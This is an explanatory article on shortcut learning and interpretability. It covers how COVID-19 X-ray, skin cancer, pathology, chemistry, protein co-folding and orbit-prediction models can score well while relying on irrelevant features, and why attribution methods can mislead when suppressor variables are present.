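where *f* is the classifier's output and *x′* is a COVID-negative X-ray drawn at random from the training images *D*. The method blends *x′* into *x*, with α as the share of *x* in the blend, and measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in pixel *i*. It multiplies this response by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many choices of *x′* and α.

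The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative images, and arrows that authors had drawn on the published figures. In one X-ray from a COVID-19 patient, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. Radiologists don't routinely use image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart to look for COVID-19.

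A saliency map can mislead, so the researchers also made counterfactuals with a pair of competing neural networks. One network altered negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, while the other was trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. A second pair worked in the opposite direction. Training also required that an image converted one way and then back match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

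The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also had different markers and different brightness at the borders. The networks that altered the images learned from the datasets, not the classifiers, so their changes alone show only which shortcuts were available. However, the classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on.

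### Swapping the markers

The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers took one positive and one negative image and exchanged their laterality markers, leaving the lungs untouched. They print the classifier's scores in log odds, which convert to probabilities as follows:

| X-ray | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
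| COVID-positive | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| COVID-negative | About 1 in a million | 49.8% |

A printed letter changed the classifier's prediction for the healthy patient from almost certainly healthy to about equally likely to be healthy or ill. The classifier's diagnosis of the positive image did not change, so it did not rely on the letter alone.

Any edit to an image might change a neural network's score, so the experiment needed a control. For each image, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker and recorded how much each swap changed the score. They calculated *p* = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* is the number that changed the score more than the marker did. The reported values, about 0.001 and 0.005, mean that no random patch had a larger effect than the marker on the positive image and four did on the negative one.

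They repeated the test with patients' shoulders, which tended to touch the top of the frame in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the predicted probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. The classifier would still have labeled the X-ray negative, but only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

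The faulty models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that at least one had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research, and that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent. Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why some shortcuts survive an external test

Testing a model on data from another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The shortcut keeps working if the model can still detect the feature and the feature is still correlated with the disease in the same direction.

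Models can detect many of these features in images from almost any hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher in the external tests. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a classifier that recognises men will do better than chance at both without detecting any disease.

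The second condition is less certain. In Dataset I, front-to-back views made up 26% of positive images and 40% of negative ones. In Dataset II the difference was reversed, at 58.1% and 4.7%. A classifier that had learned this difference from one dataset would have done worse on the other, so the external test would have revealed the problem. But shoulder position differed in the same direction in both datasets, so reliance on it could have contributed to the 0.70 to 0.76 that remained.

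On this basis the researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. They measured the loss of about half, but judged how much of the remainder comes from shared shortcuts without removing those shortcuts and testing again.

Training on images from many hospitals helps, but how much it appears to help depends on where researchers test the model. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients, including those of a Leeds hospital trust that had supplied no training images. They did poorly on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, a weakness that testing only in Leeds would have missed.

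Shortcuts may not explain the failure in Granada. The Spanish images came already cropped, and 76 of the 426 positive ones showed no visible disease. The models also routinely failed on cases radiologists had rated mild and on patients with other lung conditions.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

Printed markers are easy to point out once someone has noticed them, but a shortcut can also be a tint or texture spread across the whole image. A saliency map, which highlights important regions, cannot isolate that kind of shortcut. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, Lee explains that this makes saliency maps a poor fit for dermatology, where relevant features overlap and differ in tone and texture.

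Earlier research had suggested that skin cancer classifiers use irrelevant features. Winkler and colleagues (2019) linked the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles to changes in how well a neural network recognised melanoma. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) searched for the features classifiers use without deciding in advance which ones to look for.

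They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model of which a later version received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

Each of the five classifiers had to separate melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them. None did so satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only test set the researchers knew to be new to all five.

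The researchers trained a generator for each classifier to redraw a picture so that the classifier would give it a chosen score. The new picture had to look real, and converting it back had to produce something close to the original. The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, instead of with the original, helps exclude changes that the generator makes to every picture.

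An earlier version of the method compared generated pictures with real ones that had the same classifier score. If most high-scoring photographs included a ruler, the generator might have added one even if the classifier ignored rulers. The researchers removed this comparison so that the generator would make only changes that affected the score.

Two dermatologists then examined the pairs, which came from 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. Each image had one pair for each of the five classifiers. The dermatologists worked independently and did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version it had classified as malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the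 researchers turned these descriptions into a list of attributes for the rest. The researchers counted an attribute as pointing towards melanoma if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Darker growth | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Recognised sign |
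| More colours | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable: may indicate age or sun exposure |
| Redness | Depends on the classifier and type of image | Debatable: occurs with melanoma and with irritated harmless growths |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope images | Debatable: may show where on the body the growth is |
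| Skin grooves | Towards benign in two classifiers | Debatable: may indicate age, sun exposure or place on the body |
| Pink tint or lighting | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly undesirable |

DeGrave and colleagues call the middle group debatable because each attribute could carry real medical information, although they found that none of the background attributes was an established sign that dermatologists commonly use. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, so brown spots are a reasonable hint about the patient's risk, but they are only weak evidence of whether a particular growth is cancer. The classifiers' disagreement is more worrying than their use of such hints, because the same spots cannot be evidence both for and against melanoma.

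Darker skin around a lesion consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma. The effect was most noticeable in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generators may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so the audit does not show which mattered. Either would be a problem, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin, and even a classifier that responds only to lighting could make systematic errors for patients with dark skin.

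ModelDerm is the exception in the table's first row. On dermatoscope images, it associated darker pigment with harmless growths, while the dermatologists and the other four classifiers associated it with malignant ones. ModelDerm had been trained only on ordinary photographs. It missed one melanoma that it would have classified correctly in a version of the image with lighter pigment, redder skin and less hair. On ordinary photographs, it made the usual association between darker pigment and malignancy but still agreed poorly with the dermatologists overall.

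Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, but other classifiers predicted melanoma better.

These results depend on the generators having changed only the features that affected the classifiers' scores. Ideally the researchers would have altered one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the score, as with the X-ray markers, but nobody can reliably add an irregular pigment network to a photograph without changing anything else. Colour is easier to change on its own, so they shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection by a fixed amount, in a range of directions, and compared each classifier's scores before and after.

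The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' readings had indicated. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could produce a similar tint.

The check confirms only one of many attributes. The dermatologists could also report only differences they could see and describe. An audit of this kind would probably miss patterns that specialists don't see, such as those that let networks predict from knee X-rays who abstained from beer.

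### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

The classifiers discussed so far all date from before 2025, and most learned one task from labelled images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that can be adapted to many tasks. It has learned from a huge collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. A model cannot learn to link a marker to a diagnosis it never receives, so this kind of training might avoid the problem.

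Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) still found shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, whose title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

Their medical example uses PubMedCLIP, which learned by matching radiology images to their captions. The researchers again combined NIH X-rays with the COVID-19 images from publications and websites, this time including 193 negative images from the second source. The small classifier they trained on top of PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from the second source. The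 test set contained only 25 of those, so 40% is about ten mistakes.

The researchers checked whether the fault was already in PubMedCLIP. The model turns each image *x* into a list of numbers Φ(*x*), and the similarity of two images is the dot product ⟨Φ(*x*), Φ(*x′*)⟩. The method BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP correctly matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, but the similarity came from text written on both images rather than from the lungs.

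Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the model learned. Text inside a picture helps match it to a caption, so training strengthens the model's response to text whatever the disease. They tested this on CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP derives, by having it classify eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put the same logo on every photograph. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, it scored 85.0% with the logos in place. They report no such fix for the X-ray model, and the link between text and its false diagnoses is an inference from the BiLRP results. Erasing the text from the X-rays and running the classifier again would test that link more directly.

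A shortcut in a foundation model can pass into every classifier built on it. This is a particular concern in pathology because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) audited ten publicly available models and introduced a robustness index, which measures how far biological features, such as cancer type, outweigh hospital features in a model's internal representation. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that biological features outweighed hospital features. For all but one model, the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy.

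A model can represent which hospital an image came from without any classifier using that information, but the pattern of errors suggests that classifiers did use it. When the classifiers got the type of cancer wrong, de Jong and colleagues could trace the mistakes to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

Larger training datasets seem to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.692) but no model was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals. More recently, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the problem by training ten existing models further.

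The chest drain is still the standard test case for chest X-rays. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in patients with drains and 0.770 in patients without. They examined MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays, by attaching 17 small classifiers at successive depths of its image network. The gap was much smaller for the last classifier, which had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

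The researchers still found signs of a shortcut. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, a small object such as a red square affected a network's confidence only in its later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected it earlier. In MedCLIP, confidence for patients with and without collapsed lungs diverged late, which is consistent with the network using a drain as a shortcut. But they measured confidence as a prediction's distance from 0.5, which doesn't show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards or away from a collapsed lung. They also saw an early rise that might come from differences between scanners, but one scanner maker's test images included only four collapsed lungs, and its X-rays also had a printed R.

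Pedersen and colleagues urge caution about their results because the data contain errors. One image in a Spanish chest X-ray collection showed a skull. For patients without a collapsed lung, another neural network had produced the drain labels. When the researchers inspected five images by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain. Such label errors mix the two groups of patients and could hide part of the difference between them.

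## Can a model predict well and still get the science wrong?

Anyone who audits an X-ray or skin cancer classifier relies on specialists' judgement of which features should matter, and specialists can be mistaken. Researchers can check explanations more reliably in chemistry and physics, where a well-tested law sometimes gives the right answer. In other cases, they write the rule that produces the labels, so they know what a correct explanation would contain.

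### Molecules labelled by a known rule

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, and models can predict from a molecule's structure whether it will bind. Chemists often don't know which of the molecule's atoms are responsible, so they can't check whether the model's explanation is right. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 16 binding rules based on ten common groups of atoms. Under one rule, a molecule binds if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. They labelled real molecules from a public database according to each rule and trained two kinds of neural network on the labels.

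The researchers also balanced the data. A rule about three groups allows eight combinations of present and absent groups, and they included 1,200 molecules for each, so a model couldn't score perfectly by detecting only one group.

To explain the predictions, they used Integrated Gradients. It works like the Expected Gradients method from the COVID-19 X-ray study, but compares each input with one fixed reference, here a blank molecule. Each atom gets a score. The researchers then calculated an attribution AUC, which is the chance that a random atom in the groups the rule requires scores higher than a random atom elsewhere in the molecule. For groups that the rule forbids, they reversed the signs first. These are some of the results for one of the two networks:

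| Rule for binding | Model AUC on held-out molecules | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 |

The predictions were almost perfect for every rule, but for the more complicated rules the attributions often fell on the wrong atoms. Either the network had learned a different rule, or it had learned the right one and Integrated Gradients had highlighted the wrong atoms. To find out which, the researchers altered molecules at the atoms with unexpected scores. One molecule satisfied the rule about amine, ether and phenyl, and the network gave it a 97% probability of binding. After a small change that left all three groups in place, the probability fell to 20%. The researchers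 found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

A single failure of this kind proves that the network does not follow the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions pointed to the right atoms. Making equally small changes at low-scoring atoms, as a control like the random patches in the X-ray study, would strengthen that evidence.

The most extreme result came from 15,224 molecules in a collection that chemists use to study the protein ADRB2. McCloskey and colleagues relabelled them according to a hypothesis that binding requires a benzene ring and a short carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen group. The network's AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance. Only the charged nitrogen consistently stood out in the attributions. When the researchers altered a molecule so that it broke the rule, the predicted probability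 of binding fell only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

### Why a good test score does not identify the rule

A test can distinguish the true rule from a substitute only if it includes a case on which the two disagree. Suppose that such cases make up a share ε of a collection. The chance that a random test of *n* cases contains none of them is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The ADRB2 test set had about 1,500 molecules. If the two rules gave different answers for one molecule in 1,000, there would be a 22% chance that the test set contained no such molecules, and a model that used the substitute rule would then get a perfect score. Even if the test set included one or two, the score would hardly change. If the whole collection contains none, ε is zero and no test drawn from it, however large, can distinguish the two rules.

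Chemical collections make this likely because chemists choose which molecules to make and test, and some groups of atoms tend to occur together. McCloskey and colleagues could balance the groups named in their rules, but not everything that occurred with them. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found that attributions missed fewer of the atoms that mattered after they added inactive molecules containing the same fragments as the active ones. Attributions to irrelevant atoms came largely from fragments that tend to occur together, and correcting for those correlations made the true rule easier to see.

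### The right product for the wrong reason

In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to the Molecular Transformer's predictions for real reactions. This network takes the starting chemicals as text and outputs the product as text. Its first answer was correct for about 90% of test reactions from American patents.

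In one of their examples, a reaction attaches a new group to a benzene ring that already carries a fluorine atom. According to textbook chemistry, the group already on the ring largely determines where the new one goes. Fluorine directs it to the opposite side of the ring, called the para position. Some other groups direct it to the meta position, two places away. The model correctly predicted the para product, but the attributions assigned little importance to the fluorine and far more to another chemical in the mixture.

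The researchers then replaced the fluorine with groups that direct to the meta position, but the model still predicted para. Para reactions were so much more common than meta ones in the patents that always predicting para would be right for 98% of the training reactions of this type.

To test whether the imbalance could cause the error, the researchers trained the same kind of network on artificial reactions. With equal numbers of para and meta products, it learned to predict both equally often. With nine para reactions for every meta one, it was biased towards para, though longer training reduced the bias. With 100 to one, it never learned to predict a meta product. The network could therefore learn the chemistry from balanced data, which the patents did not provide.

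The model did better on another reaction, in which oxygen attaches to one of two double bonds. The attributions highlighted two methyl groups that do determine which bond reacts, and the model correctly predicted two further examples from the literature. The evidence is modest, since in the first example the model gave the right product a probability only 0.025 higher than the wrong one.

Part of the 90% accuracy came from test reactions that closely resembled training reactions. Kovács and colleagues moved every test reaction whose product was too similar to a training product into the training set. Accuracy fell to 80.9%, and to 74.6% with a stricter limit on similarity. A second model, which represents molecules as graphs instead of text, fell from 85.6% to 69.3%. Both models trained on a larger share of the data after the change, so a lack of training examples doesn't explain the drop.

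### Binding strength without the binding

Andrea Mastropietro, Giuseppe Pasculli and Jürgen Bajorath examined six neural networks that predict how strongly a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, binds to a protein. Each network received a graph with connections within the ligand, within the protein, and between the two. Binding depends on how the ligand and protein fit together, so a chemist would expect the connections between them to matter most.

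The researchers scored every connection with EdgeSHAPer, a method they had developed for such graphs, and looked at the 25 most important for each prediction. According to the University of Bonn's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), most of the networks relied mainly on the ligand and had in effect memorised the binding strengths of similar ligands, largely regardless of the protein. Two of the six used more of the connections between ligand and protein when binding was stronger. Bajorath said that simpler methods could make equally good predictions.

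The study compared EdgeSHAPer with a second attribution method built on different principles, which makes it less likely that EdgeSHAPer alone produced the pattern. Other binding models have passed a similar check. In *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022), the models' attributions agreed with notes that experts had made, before the modelling began, on which parts of a molecule drive binding.

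### Binding sites that should no longer work

A more direct test of whether a model uses the fit between ligand and protein is to destroy the fit. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four co-folding models that predict a protein's shape and its ligand's position together. When given the binding site, AlphaFold3 places over 93% of ligands correctly on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based method.

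The main test case was CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP, and some are positively charged, which attracts ATP's negative charge. Masters and colleagues replaced all eleven in three ways:

- With glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts
- With phenylalanine, a bulky one that repels water and fills the space
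- With amino acids as different as possible in size and polarity from the originals

With glycine, all four models left the ATP in essentially the same place. With phenylalanine, some moved it, but two kept it entirely inside the site, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The third change did not dislodge the ATP. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, which was not. Three models placed MEK1's ligand correctly in the unaltered protein and kept it there through all three changes. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

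Masters and colleagues then ran physics simulations to check whether the ligand should still bind. In CDK2, ATP was bound 61% of the time in the unaltered site, 42% with glycine, and never with either of the other replacements. The glycine result is poor evidence against the models because ATP might still bind to that site, but the other two results are much better evidence.

Changes to the ligand gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 eventually placed part of the molecule outside the site, but the other two models' predictions hardly changed. In another protein, they blocked the places where glucose forms bonds, one at a time. Chai-1 placed the glucose outside the site after the first change, which they regard as the expected response. But in their own simulation the altered glucose stayed bound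 81% of the time, so Chai-1 may have been too sensitive to the change.

They also altered the binding sites of 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold3 on them. For the original proteins, 78% of high-confidence predictions were correct. After the alterations, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position, depending on the type of change. AlphaFold3's confidence score was little help in detecting the problem.

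Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs are the cause. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of these models receive the sequences of related proteins and the structures of similar ones, called templates. A search for related proteins will probably return the same list after eleven changes to the sequence, so most of the input stays the same. The templates may matter less than the related sequences, since *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found no significant difference between AlphaFold3 with and without templates. It also found that all four methods it compared did better on cases resembling their training data.

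Work on newer models has found related problems. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested Boltz-2, which also predicts binding strength. Boltz-2 was best at picking out binding molecules for proteins whose ligands resembled compounds in its training data. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026), Boltz-2 and AlphaFold3 both predicted measured changes in protein shape with limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with large effects. AlphaFold3 can also be insensitive to changes far beyond the binding site. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, on average up to 40% of a protein's amino acids could change before the predicted fold differed meaningfully from the original.

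*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* provides the best evidence in the models' favour, using new experimental structures of a single enzyme. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 92% to 94% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 83% for a traditional docking program, and they could accurately position ligands unlike those they had trained on. Their most common error in position was only about one ångström, roughly the length of a chemical bond. A model that merely recognised the enzyme's usual binding site could get the area right but would have more trouble with the exact position. The models may have learned a good deal about how ligands sit in working sites without learning when a site stops working. Their training data consist of real structures, which include few ruined sites with a ligand beside them.

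### A model of planetary orbits

Newton's law of gravitation gives an unusually clear standard for judging a model. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn this law.

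They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R², the share of the variation they account for, above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

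Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on new tasks. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a related quantity from a few examples. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge as Newton did, each copy would give similar answers for planets in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

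For the force itself, they trained the network further on orbits labelled with the true strength of the force and had it predict the force elsewhere. They passed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program could combine masses and distance by addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses. They ran it on five samples of predictions:

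| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out distance. In the second formula, the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest, whereas under Newton's law, tripling a planet's distance cuts the force to a ninth.

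Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. But the same trained network made all the predictions, and symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits. The five formulas may therefore be poor approximations of predictions that follow no simple law.

The search itself could find the right answer. When the researchers gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples. The comparison somewhat favors the simple method, because the network had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. The researchers reduced this difficulty by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. They also trained a new network on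 pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the formula from that network, $m_1/e^r$, was still wrong.

They tried a smaller version of the test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most results were poor. Newton's law appears many times in such models' training data, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied.

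A study of the board game Othello shows more clearly what a network can learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and over 99% of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. When they trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move, which was all its original training required.

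### Ellipses instead of forces

A network might also have learned a correct account of orbits that the test was not designed to detect. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Someone who knows the ellipse can predict where the planet will go without calculating any force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton* and first found a fault in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, its internal representation of the bins matched their true positions with an R² of only 0.86. In that representation, a circular orbit became a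 blurred cloud, which makes it hard to calculate distance, let alone force.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added a little random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions each network could use and used linear probes to test what it represented internally. A linear probe checks whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity.

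| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

With a long history, the network represented Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly, and it also made the more accurate predictions. With only two positions, it represented Newton's force. The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws of motion give the next position approximately as

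$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a_t(\Delta t)^2$$

where *a* is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms come directly from the two positions, so the acceleration is the only thing left for the network to work out. Every sun in these simulations also had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position.

Neither team's data could support Newton's account over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and the share ε of cases where the two accounts differ was zero. A force law becomes necessary when something else, such as the pull of another large planet, disturbs the orbit.

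The reply does not overturn the original result. The first network had a poor map of space, and nothing suggests that it had learned Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues show that a researcher who probes only for force could conclude that a network has learned no physics when it has learned a good geometric description. Their own probes have a similar weakness, since a linear probe can miss a quantity that the network stores in a more complicated form, or find one that the network stores but never uses.

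Vafa and colleagues designed their test on new tasks partly to avoid this problem. It compares how a network treats similar and different states, so it doesn't matter how the network stores them. But the researcher must still specify which states should count as similar, and Vafa and colleagues used Newtonian mechanics to do this. A network organised around ellipses could do badly on that test and still predict every orbit in the data correctly.

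## Can a faithful explanation of a good model look wrong?

Some of the chemistry networks' attributions fell on unexpected atoms because the networks had learned the wrong rule. But an accurate explanation can look wrong even when the model has learned the best possible rule. One cause is a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features. *X*₁ is a measurement of the outcome *Y* contaminated by *X*₂, which is independent of *Y*, so that *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The model *X*₁ + *X*₂ removes the contamination and predicts *Y* perfectly.

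Suppose one case has *Y* = 1 and *X*₂ = 3. Then *X*₁ = −2, and the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. If both features average zero, SHAP's rule for linear models (the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average) gives *X*₁ a score of −2 and *X*₂ a score of +3. The larger score belongs to the feature that carries no information about *Y*. Neither the model nor the calculation is wrong, because the model needs *X*₂ to correct *X*₁.

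It is unclear what it means for this model to "use" *X*₂. If *X*₂ rose in the world, *X*₁ would fall by the same amount and the output would stay the same. The output changes only if someone alters the number entered for *X*₂ without changing *X*₁.

### A noisy measurement

Real models seldom cancel noise perfectly. In Haufe and colleagues' other example, *Y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance, *X*₁ is *Y* plus noise, and *X*₂ is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The best possible classifier predicts +1 when *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ is positive, with weights

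$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor α only sets the overall scale. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one. *X*₁ alone gives the right answer about 87% of the time. Adding *X*₂ raises this to about 97%, even though *X*₂ alone is right only 50% of the time.

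Age can play this part in medicine. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary at 75 may be a warning sign at 25. A good model allows for this by giving age a negative weight. The weight might look wrong to a doctor, because old age doesn't protect anyone from the disease, but it applies only to comparisons between patients with the same blood pressure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model could wrongly conclude that it influences the disease.

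### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has it if a feature gets a non-zero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here *e*ⱼ is the score of feature *X*ⱼ, and the struck-out symbol means "is not independent of". In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what common methods do with the noisy example, and most of the methods fail the standard.

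| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear model, gradients | Change in output per unit of the feature | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average change in expected output from learning the feature | Not zero |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a reference input and the real one | Not zero |
| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted around one input | Not zero |
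| Counterfactuals | Smallest change to the input that alters the prediction | Part of the change |
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the feature, with the others drawn independently | A sloping line |
| Linear activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | Zero |
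| FIRM | How much the average output differs between cases with different values of the feature | Zero |

The last two succeed because they account for how the features vary together in the data. In the simplest example, the model's output equals *Y*, so its covariance with *X*₂ is zero.

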